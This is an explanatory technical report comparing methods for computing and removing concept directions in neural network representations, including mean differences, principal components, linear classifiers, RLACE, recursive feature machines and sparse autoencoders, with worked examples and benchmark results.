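# Methods for finding concept directions in neural network representations

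## What a concept direction is and how it is removed

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that represents a concept a person would recognise, such as "striped", "wearing a hat" or "positive sentiment". Researchers compute these vectors to check whether a network represents a concept, to measure how strongly its output depends on the concept, and to remove the concept. Removal is the most consequential of these uses. For example, a network trained to detect skin cancer in photographs may rely on a band-aid or ruler beside the lesion, and an engineer who can remove "band-aid" from the network's internal state does not have to retrain it. But different methods often produce vectors that point in different directions for the same concept. It therefore matters which method finds a direction whose removal takes out only that concept, and whether the same method does so in other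 networks.

### Activation space

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list, called its activations for that input. These activations are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. The last blocks of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, output a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. To get one vector per image, researchers either average across the grid's cells or join all its numbers into one long list.

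To find a concept direction, researchers first choose a layer and split the network there. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes the split network as one function that turns an input into activations, followed by another that turns the activations into a score for each class. In much recent work, the first function is a large pretrained network, called the backbone, which researchers leave unchanged. Common choices are CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing concepts from image representations, uses all three and trains a small classifier on their last-layer activations.

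The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early sign of it came in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed shift turned female words into male ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Elhage and colleagues (2022) with popularizing the term, and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025, up from two in 2022. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known exceptions. The most famous is the circle on which some language models place the days of the week, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described in *Not All Language Model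 Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has reopened the question of what the gaps between the days on that circle mean.

By contrast, no counterexample can refute the weak version, because any concept that isn't a direction can be left out of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of data. They cite a case in which the result depended on how the concept was worded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear classifier using its activations to tell black pieces from white ones was right only 62 to 75% of the time. With the same network and board, accuracy reached 99% when the classifier distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" instead.

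### From linear probes to concept activation vectors

A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained such classifiers, which they called probes, to predict an image's class from the activations at each of many layers of an already trained network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, because a probe measures the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Yet a later layer never holds more information about the image than an earlier one, because it receives only what the earlier layer passed on. Linear probes measure only how easily a weighted sum can extract the information, and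 this improves with depth.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the network's own classes with any concept that a user can illustrate with examples, and studied the classifier's weights themselves. To find a direction for "striped", the paper's recurring example, the user collects photographs of striped things (some experiments used only 30 images from a search engine) and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network up to the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

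Kim and colleagues test whether stripes matter when the network recognises a zebra. For each zebra photograph, they compute how fast the network's "zebra" score rises as the activations move a tiny step along the CAV. This is a directional derivative, the dot product of the score's gradient with the CAV. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards "stripes" raises the "zebra" score for nearly all the photographs, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

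A classifier trained to separate two sets of random images also returns a vector, so a CAV can be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the score can depend on the batch, with a user getting 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They also prove, under fairly mild conditions, that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of random images. The TCAV score may still vary, because it counts only whether the sensitivity is positive, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the result for a photograph whose sensitivity is at or near zero. Using more images also does not remove the disagreement between methods, since each method converges to its own vector.

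### Detecting, measuring, removing

The zebra test is one of three uses for a concept direction. It measures sensitivity. The other two are detection and removal.

To detect a concept, one takes the dot product v·h of the concept's direction v with an input's activations h, and uses it as a score for how much of the concept the input contains. The usual measure of success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Suppose two striped images score 5 and 2, and two plain ones score 3 and 1. The striped image scores higher in three of the four possible striped-plain pairs (5 > 3, 5 > 1 and 2 > 1), so the AUC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

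A high AUC shows that a linear probe can extract the information, but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two. The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for changing the output. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared layers in three models that handle several kinds of input besides text. Adding a concept vector changed the output most at layers between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while a probe read the concept best at layers anywhere from 29% of the way through to the very end.

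### Removal by orthogonal projection

To remove a concept from the activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along the concept direction v:

h' = h − (v·h)v

Here v has length 1. The dot product v·h is the amount of v in h, and h' is what remains after subtracting that amount of v from h. This operation is an orthogonal projection, so v·h' is exactly zero for every input.

Projecting out a concept direction can also change the activations of inputs that lack the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first equals the brightness of the image, plus 1 if the image contains stripes, and the second equals the brightness alone. A plain image of brightness 2 then has the activations (2, 2), and the same image with stripes added has (3, 2). Stripes move the activations in the direction v = (1, 0). For the striped image, v·h is 3, and the projection gives (3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0)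 = (0, 2). The plain image also ends up at (0, 2), so the activations no longer show which image had stripes. But the projection has also changed the plain image's first activation from 2 to 0. If later layers use that activation, the network may now get the plain image wrong.

The direction that detects stripes best is the first activation minus the second. The subtraction cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for striped images and 0 for plain ones, so the AUC is 1 at any brightness. Scaled to length 1, this direction is about (0.71, −0.71). Projecting it out leaves the plain image at (2, 2) but moves the striped image to (2.5, 2.5), so the rest of the network receives the activations of a slightly brighter plain image.

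Brightness is a distractor in this example, meaning variation that is unrelated to the concept but affects which direction a classifier picks. The simplest way to compute a direction is to subtract the average plain image from the average striped image, which gives (1, 0) if both groups are equally bright on average. A good classifier would choose something close to (0.71, −0.71). Removing the first direction removes the stripes but also changes the brightness, while removing the second leaves brightness unchanged but keeps some of the stripes. Experiments are needed to determine which error matters more, because that depends on how the later layers use each number.

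In real networks too, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) controlled whether a concept appeared in images, for instance by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured how the activations moved when it did. In the image-recognition network VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to that movement than the classifier's vector was at all 13 layers they tested, although the classifier's vector separated the images better.

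Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a more general reason to distinguish a difference of averages from a classifier's weights. A difference of averages is a displacement between two points in activation space, while a classifier's weights define a function that assigns a number to each point. Both are lists of the same length, but they change differently when the units change. If the first activation were measured in metres, for example, switching to centimetres would multiply the first entry of the displacement by 100 and divide the first weight by 100. Anyone who subtracts along a classifier's weights therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that the units of the different activations are comparable.

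Instead of using projection, many researchers remove a concept by adding a multiple of its vector, h + αv, with a negative α. This requires choosing α, and Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that the best value varies with the concept and the measure of success, so a comparison of methods would partly measure how well each had been tuned. They chose projection because it leaves nothing to tune and, unlike addition, doesn't depend on the length of v. Ravfogel and colleagues observed in 2020 that a single projection often fails to eliminate a concept, and proposed repeating it with new directions until no linear classifier can detect the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues decided against this for their benchmark, partly because the directions of different concepts are often correlated, so repeated projections may badly damage features unrelated to the concept.

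### What the methods are called

Labels for groups of methods are inconsistent, and "optimization-based" and "statistical" can mislead. Zaigrajew and colleagues call a direction "optimization-based" if it comes from logistic regression or a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest margin between two groups. They call differences of averages "statistical". But "statistical" can also cover everything computed from a given set of activations, including probes, SVMs and principal components (the directions along which data vary most). "Optimization-based" is then kept for directions found by a search with some other objective, such as changing the model's output. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) divide methods in this second way in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, but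 call the groups "input reading" and "output optimization". An SVM therefore counts as optimization-based only under the first scheme.

Other papers group the methods differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025) divides them into mean-based, probe-based and variance-based methods, while *MAxBench* (2026) groups them by whether they return a single direction, a subspace, a collection of directions or a curved surface. Neither use of "optimisation-based" has a stronger mathematical basis, since nearly every method optimises something. A principal component maximises variance, and Pahde and colleagues derive even the difference of averages as the solution to a least-squares problem. The rest of this report therefore calls each method by its own name and uses a source's label only where the source states its findings in those terms.

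## Directions computed from averages, principal components and linear classifiers

Every method in this section computes a vector from sets of activations at a chosen layer, usually one set from examples with the concept (the positives) and one from examples without it (the negatives). The methods don't use later layers, so they don't account for what the network does with these activations.

In the two-activation layer from the previous section, stripes move the activations along (1, 0), and a change in brightness moves them along (1, 1). Suppose that half the images are striped, and that brightness has the same average in striped and unstriped images and a variance of 4 in each group, so brightness varies much more than the stripes do.

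### Differences of averages

The mean-difference direction is the average activation of the positives, m₊, minus the average activation of the negatives, m₋:

v = m₊ − m₋

scaled to length 1. In the example this is (1, 0). The computation takes about n × d additions for n examples with d activations each, and there is nothing to tune.

The method assumes that the two sets differ, on average, only in the concept. Any other average difference ends up in the vector. CelebA, one of the datasets in the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, consists of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Of the training photographs labelled "mustache", 99.96% are also labelled "male", compared with 42% of all training photographs. The mean difference for "mustache" therefore contains much of the difference between men and women, and projecting it out would remove some information about sex as well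 as about mustaches.

Outliers can also distort averages. If one of ten striped images has an activation of 100 where the others have 1, the average is almost 11, although the median is still 1. The median difference therefore subtracts the median of each activation in one set from its median in the other. But it misses any feature that is active in fewer than half of the examples. An activation that is zero for every plain image and positive for 40% of the striped ones contributes nothing, because both medians are zero. In the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, using the median instead of the mean made little difference to detection. With DINOv2, the average AUC on CelebA was 0.83 for both, and on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, it was 0.86 for the mean and 0.85 for the median.

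### FastCAV and the pattern-based CAV

Two methods with names of their own give the same direction as the mean difference. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the average of all the examples, positive and negative together, from the average of the positives. If the two sets are equally large, the overall average lies halfway between m₊ and m₋, so

v = m₊ − (m₊ + m₋)/2 = (m₊ − m₋)/2

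This is half the mean difference, and scaling it to length 1 removes the factor of a half. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the sets need not be the same size. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the factor becomes n₋/(n₊ + n₋), and the direction stays the same.

The pattern-based CAV of Pahde and colleagues has a different starting point. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas this method predicts the activations from the label. Let t be 1 for an example with the concept and 0 for one without it. For each activation a separately, the method fits a straight line, a = ht + b, by least squares. The slopes h, one per activation, form the vector:

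h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

If a fraction p of the examples has the concept, the variance of the label is p(1 − p) and its covariance with the activations is p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives m₊ − m₋. Pahde and colleagues use the labels +1 and −1 instead, which changes only the length. The method can give a different direction if the labels are graded, for example by how much of the photograph a band-aid covers, or if the user adds a constraint, such as requiring most entries to be zero.

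Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the mean difference, FastCAV and the pattern-based CAV as three separate methods. The cosine similarity between their vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.99 in every experiment, and the remaining difference can only come from numerical error. A result that holds for all three should therefore count as a single result.

### AurA

AurA weights each activation by how well it detects the concept by itself. *Whispering Experts* (2024) introduced the method to dampen the units of a language model that are most active on toxic text, with no parameter to tune. To get a direction from it, Zaigrajew and colleagues compute the AUC of each activation j, using that activation alone as the score, and set

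v_j = 2(AUC_j − 0.5) if AUC_j is above 0.5, and v_j = 0 otherwise.

An activation with an AUC of 0.75 gets a weight of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets a weight of 1. In the striped example, the second activation depends only on brightness. Its AUC is 0.5 and its weight is 0, so AurA also gives (1, 0).

Because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores, extreme values have little influence on the weights, and multiplying an activation by a positive constant doesn't change its weight. But AurA gives a weight of 0 to every activation that falls when the concept appears, even though an activation with an AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one with 0.9 and only needs its sign reversed. The entries of an AurA vector are therefore never negative, so two such vectors can't point in opposite directions.

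The choice of method matters for concepts that are opposites. In the Waterbirds dataset, each image shows a bird pasted onto a background of either land or water. With CLIP, the mean differences for "land" and "water" had a cosine similarity of −0.76, so they pointed in largely opposite directions. The two AurA vectors had a similarity of 0.04, so they were nearly perpendicular.

### Principal components

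The first principal component of a set of activations, the direction along which they vary most, is the unit vector v that maximises

Σ (v·(hᵢ − m))²

where hᵢ is the activation vector of example i and m is the average of all of them. The formula contains no labels. Researchers who use it as a concept direction assume that the concept is the main thing that varies in the data, and they try to make this true through their choice of data. Zaigrajew and colleagues test three such choices.

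The simplest way to apply principal component analysis is to use the activations from all the examples, both positive and negative. For the striped images, this gives a direction of about (0.72, 0.70), which is almost pure brightness, because brightness has a variance of 4, while the presence of stripes in half of the images adds a variance of only 0.25.

Using only the positives removes the difference between the two groups. All the positives in the example have stripes, so only brightness varies among them, and the first component is the brightness direction, (0.71, 0.71). This version can find a concept only if the concept's strength varies more than anything else among the positives.

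Results on CelebA suggest that real data have the same problem. For each attribute, Zaigrajew and colleagues found the other attribute with the most similar direction. The cosine similarity between the two averaged between 0.96 and 0.98 with principal components, depending on the backbone, and between 0.17 and 0.35 with a linear SVM. The principal components for different attributes were thus often almost the same vector, as one would expect if they mostly captured the main variation among photographs of faces. Principal components work better when the concept is the main source of variation in the data. When half of the images contained heavy artificial noise, the first component separated noisy from clean images perfectly in CLIP and SigLIP, although the AUC in DINOv2 was only 0.84.

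The third version, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, uses differences between activations. The benchmark's implementation pairs each positive example with a negative one, subtracts the negative's activations from the positive's, scales each difference to length 1 so that no pair dominates, and takes the first principal component of the scaled differences.

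The first component depends on how the images are paired. In counterfactual pairs, the two images are identical except that one contains the concept, so subtraction cancels everything else. Every difference in the striped example is then exactly (1, 0). In random pairs, each difference also contains the gap in brightness between two unrelated images. That gap has a variance of 8, twice that of brightness itself, so the first component is again mostly brightness.

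Zaigrajew and colleagues compared counterfactual pairs (the same photograph with and without a watermark) with pairs of different images, using ImageNet-W, in which the watermark is a word printed across the photograph. They tested two combinations of word and image class in both CLIP and SigLIP. With counterfactual pairs from all ten classes, LAT's direction detected the watermark with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.86. With pairs of different images, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55, close to chance. The mean difference had an AUC of about 0.98 in both cases. When the counterfactual pairs all came from a single class, LAT's AUC varied more, from 0.55 to 0.91. Natural photographs rarely come in counterfactual pairs. On ISIC, where images were paired at random, LAT's AUC was 0.53 with CLIP and 0.49 with SigLIP.

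Centring can also remove the concept itself. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, as in the formula above. If every difference runs from plain to striped, that average is the shift that all the pairs share, so subtracting it leaves only the variation between pairs. Flipping the sign of a random half of the differences avoids this by bringing the average close to zero.

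The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If v maximises the variance, so does −v, and the software may return either. The user has to choose one, for instance the one that gives positive examples the higher average score. With the wrong sign, an AUC of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and adding the vector to strengthen a concept weakens it instead. Orthogonal projection is unaffected, because (v·h)v does not change when v changes sign.

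### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier predicts that the concept is present if the score s = v·h + b, where b is a constant, is positive. Training searches for the v and b that minimise the total loss over the examples. With labels t of +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, the product ts is positive when the example is on the correct side of the boundary. The three usual classifiers differ in the loss they assign to each value of ts:

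| Classifier | Loss for one example | ts = −1 | ts = 0 | ts = 1 | ts = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−ts)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Ridge | (1 − ts)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Linear SVM | max(0, 1 − ts) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logistic regression loss always falls as ts rises, but by less and less. Ridge penalises any deviation from scores of +1 and −1, so it penalises an example far on the correct side (ts = 3) as heavily as one on the wrong side (ts = −1). The SVM loss is zero for every example beyond ts = 1, so the boundary depends only on the support vectors, the examples with ts ≤ 1.

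Researchers usually regularise this loss by adding a penalty on large weights. The L2 penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. Ridge includes it by definition, and SVMs normally use it. The L1 penalty uses absolute values instead of squares and sets many weights to exactly zero. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, note that using the L2 penalty amounts to assuming in advance that the weights follow a normal distribution, while using L1 amounts to assuming a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. They use neither penalty, because the true distribution is generally unknown.

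Regularisation changes the direction of the vector as well as its length. In the striped example, the ridge solution is proportional to

(4 + λ, −4)

where 4 is the variance of brightness and λ is the penalty for a loss averaged over the examples. Without a penalty, the direction is (0.71, −0.71), the perfect detector from the previous section. At λ = 4 it is (0.89, −0.45). As λ grows further, it approaches (1, 0), the mean difference. Schnoor and colleagues derive this limit in general for sets of equal size. So one setting moves ridge all the way from the best detector to the mean difference, and "the ridge direction" means little without the value of λ.

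Researchers often choose the penalty strength by how well the classifier detects the concept. For logistic regression and the SVM, Zaigrajew and colleagues tried 20 strengths spanning a factor of a million and kept the one with the highest AUC on held-out examples. This is a sensible way to get a good detector, but it favours directions like (0.71, −0.71) whenever there is a distractor to cancel, even if the purpose is to remove the concept.

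The scale of the activations also matters, because the same penalty affects activations with large values differently from those with small values. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling VGG16's activations before training brought the classifier's direction closer to the change in activations that the concept caused, but the mean difference was even closer.

Fisher's linear discriminant, an older classifier, shows what the mean difference leaves out. Its direction is

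v = S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations within the two groups. It records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. If all activations vary equally and independently of one another, S has no effect on the direction, and the discriminant is the mean difference. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who use this argument to justify FastCAV, acknowledge that the assumption is strong. It fails in the striped example, where the two activations share their brightness and the discriminant gives (0.71, −0.71).

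Nevertheless, FastCAV was more accurate than the full discriminant for various networks in their tests, probably because the tests used only 120 images per concept, 60 positive and 60 random. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations if one joins the whole grid into one list. 120 images are too few to estimate how so many activations vary together, so ignoring the covariances can work better than using poor estimates of them.

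Classifiers also take longer to compute than mean differences. With n examples and d activations per example, the number of steps for training an SVM grows in proportion to n² × d when d is larger than n, while the number for computing a mean difference grows in proportion to n × d. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the mean difference was 46 times faster on average and 64 times faster at most. This matters for large layers, such as the last layer of the recent image classifier EVA-02, which has over a million activations, and for users who train hundreds of vectors per concept, as Kim and colleagues do. The time saved is trivial with the 768 activations per image that Zaigrajew and colleagues use, where an SVM for Waterbirds took about a second and a mean difference took at most 0.14 seconds.

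### More dimensions than examples

A linear classifier that takes at least as many activations as there are training examples can almost always separate those examples perfectly, whatever their labels. In a plane, for example, a line can separate any three points that do not lie on one line, however they are labelled. The same is almost always true of 100 images in a space of thousands of dimensions. Perfect training accuracy is then not evidence that the classifier has found a direction for the concept.

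Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained logistic regression on 50 positive and 50 negative images for each of 148 concepts, using a late layer of ResNet-50. All 148 classifiers labeled their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%.

Logistic regression without regularisation also has no best solution when the training examples can be perfectly separated. Once every example is on the correct side, doubling all the weights doubles every ts and lowers every loss, so the weights can grow without limit and only their direction is meaningful. Many directions separate the training set perfectly, and which one is found depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step. According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest margin, as an SVM would, while the popular optimiser Adam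 ends up with a markedly different distribution of weights. Two researchers with the same images, network and loss can therefore get different concept directions if they use different optimisers. Adding an L2 penalty gives a single best solution, but that solution depends on λ.

High accuracy on new images also doesn't prove that a classifier has found the right direction. For each concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that the classifier had wrongly identified as containing the concept, and trained a second classifier to distinguish them from other images without it. Although the second classifier was trained without any images of the concept, it recognised the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, only seven points below the original, and the two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the classifiers for "sink" and "toilet" had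 a similarity of 0.44. Much of the original direction apparently represented things that tend to appear with the concept. A mean difference can have the same error, as the "mustache" case shows, because the error comes from the choice of examples.

The ratio of examples to dimensions may also explain a disagreement about how much the choice of method matters. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV and an SVM give similar vectors, and Wenkmann and Garreau also found very similar directions across methods. But the directions clearly differed in the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues. On CelebA with DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an attribute's direction and the most similar direction of another attribute was 0.82 for the mean difference and 0.17 for the SVM. These averages would be equal if the two methods gave the same vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues had 120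 images and up to a million activations, whereas Zaigrajew and colleagues had up to 1,000 images and 768 activations. The higher ratio may have let the SVM learn which activations vary together and depart from the mean difference accordingly.

### Stability and sample size

Wenkmann and Garreau tested their proof that a direction's variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random negatives. Using image, text, tabular and multimodal data, they computed 50 vectors at each sample size, from 10 to 300 negatives. The result held for logistic regression, the SVM's loss and the mean difference. The choice of layer, penalty and optimiser mainly affected the initial size of the variance. In their comparison on tabular data, the mean difference had the lowest variance for any given computing time. They recommend it, with as many negatives as practical, for removing or strengthening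 a concept.

Their analysis treats the positives as fixed, however. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples and find that the covariance of the mean difference is

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the activations in the two groups. More negatives shrink only the second term. In Broden, a popular source of labelled concept images, a typical concept has about 50 examples. If both groups vary equally, going from 50 negatives to 5,000 only halves the total variance, and no further increase can do much better. Beyond that point, the user needs more images of the concept.

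The content of the negative examples matters as well as their number. The mean difference for "striped" would be a different vector depending on whether the negatives were random photographs, plain textures or pure noise. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negatives rather arbitrary and note that earlier work largely overlooked it. To show how much can depend on the vector, they manipulated one in a ResNet-18 to push the concept's apparent influence on three classes towards signs, positive or negative, that they had picked in advance.

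The examples can all be used to compute one vector or be divided among several. For TCAV scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend computing many vectors from modest samples and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues did. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree and compute a single vector from all the examples. They also replace TCAV's yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. They prove, assuming normally distributed scores, that this can match the average of the many-vector method with no larger variance. Removing a concept by projection needs only one vector, and the most stable one comes from the full sample.

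The number of examples needed depends on the method. Zaigrajew and colleagues computed directions from 10 to 500 positives and the same number of negatives. On CelebA, the mean-based methods and LAT levelled off at around 300 per group, while logistic regression and the SVM were still improving at 500, both in AUC and in how distinct the directions for different attributes were. With the watermarks of ImageNet-W, the mean-based methods needed only 50 to 100, while the classifiers' directions kept changing up to 500. Pahde and colleagues also found that the classifiers were sensitive to the penalty and the random seed when data were scarce, and that the mean difference was more robust to small samples and wrong labels. A comparison with 50 images per concept therefore favours the mean difference, and its result may change with 500.

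## Directions found by optimising another objective

Training a linear classifier optimises only how well it separates labelled examples. It doesn't test whether projecting out the classifier's direction erases the concept, or whether the network uses that direction. The five methods in this section optimise other objectives. RLACE looks for the projection that makes the concept hardest for a classifier to predict. Recursive feature machines fit a nonlinear predictor and take the directions that most affect its predictions. Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct the activations and use labels only afterwards. Distributed alignment search and ReFT-r1 run the rest of the network and evaluate a direction by its effect on the output. All five methods keep the network's own weights fixed.

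### RLACE

Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (RLACE), introduced by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats removal as a game. One player chooses a matrix P that projects k directions out of the activations. The other trains a linear classifier with weights θ on what is left:

min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(tᵢ, θ·Phᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the activation vector of example i, tᵢ is its label and ℓ is the classifier's loss. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss and P to raise it. With k = 1, P is the orthogonal projection that removes a single concept direction. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest k that maximises the loss, because removing each further dimension also removes other information.

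For the striped images, the game leads to (1, 0), while training a classifier gives the best detector, (0.71, −0.71). Projecting out the best detector leaves the striped images slightly brighter on average, so a new classifier can still do a little better than chance. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves only the brightness, which has the same average in both groups, so a linear classifier cannot use it to tell the groups apart.

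If the loss is the squared error, removing the covariance between the activations and the label solves the game exactly. For a binary concept, this covariance points along the mean difference, as the previous section showed for the pattern-based CAV. Once that direction is removed, the remaining activations have no covariance with the label, so the classifier's best weights are all zero. No projection can raise the loss further, because those weights are available whatever the projection.

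Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for logistic regression, so they search numerically. The difficulty is that a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. With two activations, one projection might delete the first and another the second, but their average merely halves both. RLACE allows these mixtures during the search. Technically, it accepts any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have the right sum, whereas a true projection has only zeros and ones. The search repeats three steps:

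1. Hold P fixed and move θ a small step to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and move P a small step to raise the loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest allowed matrix, by shifting all its eigenvalues equally and cutting them off at 0 and 1.

Rounding the eigenvalues at the end gives a true projection. In a test with k = 6, six eigenvalues were already close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the rounding changed little.

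Alternating like this isn't guaranteed to converge, and in practice the loss went up and down. For a set of 300-dimensional word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds. After every 1,000 rounds, they froze P, trained a classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the P that gave the highest loss.

This objective rewards making the two groups indistinguishable, which does not require removing the concept from every example. Ravfogel and colleagues also applied RLACE to the raw pixels of small face photographs. For "glasses", removing one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of always guessing the more common label, but it did this by adding something like sunglasses to every face.

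*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives RLACE as a special case of a broader objective, which also allows constraints on how concepts interact and edits other than projections. A later section compares RLACE with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020.

### Recursive feature machines

Like a classifier, a recursive feature machine learns to predict the label from the activations, but its predictor can be nonlinear, and the concept direction comes from the predictor's gradients. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fit one machine to each layer of a language model, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. They needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

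Training alternates between two steps. The first is kernel ridge regression, which predicts an example's label from its similarity to each training example. The similarity of two activation vectors x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M begins as the identity, which gives ordinary distance. The second step computes the gradient gᵢ of the prediction at each training example, meaning the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

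M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The new M is the average gradient outer product. In the next round, it gives more weight to differences along directions that affected the prediction and less to the others. After a set number of rounds, the top eigenvectors of M become the concept directions.

The outer product matters when a concept doesn't steadily increase along one direction. Suppose an image has the concept if a certain activation is either very high or very low. The gradient is then positive on one side and negative on the other, so the average gradient would be close to zero. But a gradient g and its negative −g have the same outer product, so the two sides add up and the method finds the activation. A mean difference would miss this activation if high and low values were equally common. The disadvantage is that the sign of the direction is arbitrary, as it is for a principal component.

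If the predictor is linear, its gradient is the same weight vector w everywhere, so M equals wwᵀ and the top eigenvector is w. The method therefore extends linear classifiers but keeps their goal. In the striped example, any good predictor, linear or not, has to cancel the brightness, so its gradients will point roughly along (0.71, −0.71). A recursive feature machine can therefore have the same weakness as a classifier when it is used to remove a concept. Beaglehole and colleagues use their directions to detect concepts and to strengthen them by addition, neither of which tests what would remain after projecting the directions out.

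### Sparse autoencoders

Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. One activation then takes part in many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each activation vector h as a much longer list z that is almost entirely zeros:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec z

The encoder W_enc computes the features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder W_dec rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activations h. Training adjusts both matrices to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Zaigrajew and colleagues use 24,576 features for 768 activations, 32 times as many, and allow only the 64 largest features to be active for any image.

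This objective rewards any features that help reconstruct typical images, without reference to a concept, so it doesn't guarantee that one of them will represent "band-aid". Labels are used only after training, when the user chooses which features belong to the concept and converts them back into a vector in the original activation space.

There are two ways to turn a feature back into a vector. Its column in the decoder is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, while its row in the encoder shows which activations switch it on. This is the distinction that Yao and colleagues draw between a displacement and a function that assigns scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues test variants of both kinds:

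| Variant | How it weights the features | Mapped back through |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-DiffMean and SAE-FastCAV | Difference between the two groups' averages | Decoder |
| SAE-DiffMedian | Difference between the two groups' medians | Decoder |
| Sparse Activation Steering (SAS) | Difference of averages, after dropping features that are seldom active or are active in both groups | Decoder |
| SAE-LR | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | Decoder |
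| S&PTopK | Logistic regression with an L2 penalty on 16 preselected features | Encoder |
| SAE-AurA | How well each feature detects the concept by itself | Decoder or encoder |

SAE-DiffMean can add little to the ordinary mean difference. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the difference between the average latents of the positives and negatives gives the same vector as taking the difference between their average reconstructions. This vector differs from the ordinary mean difference only because of reconstruction error.

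The median version drops features that are active in fewer than half of the examples, which here means most features. This removes noise, but also features that capture only one form of the concept, such as one kind of hat.

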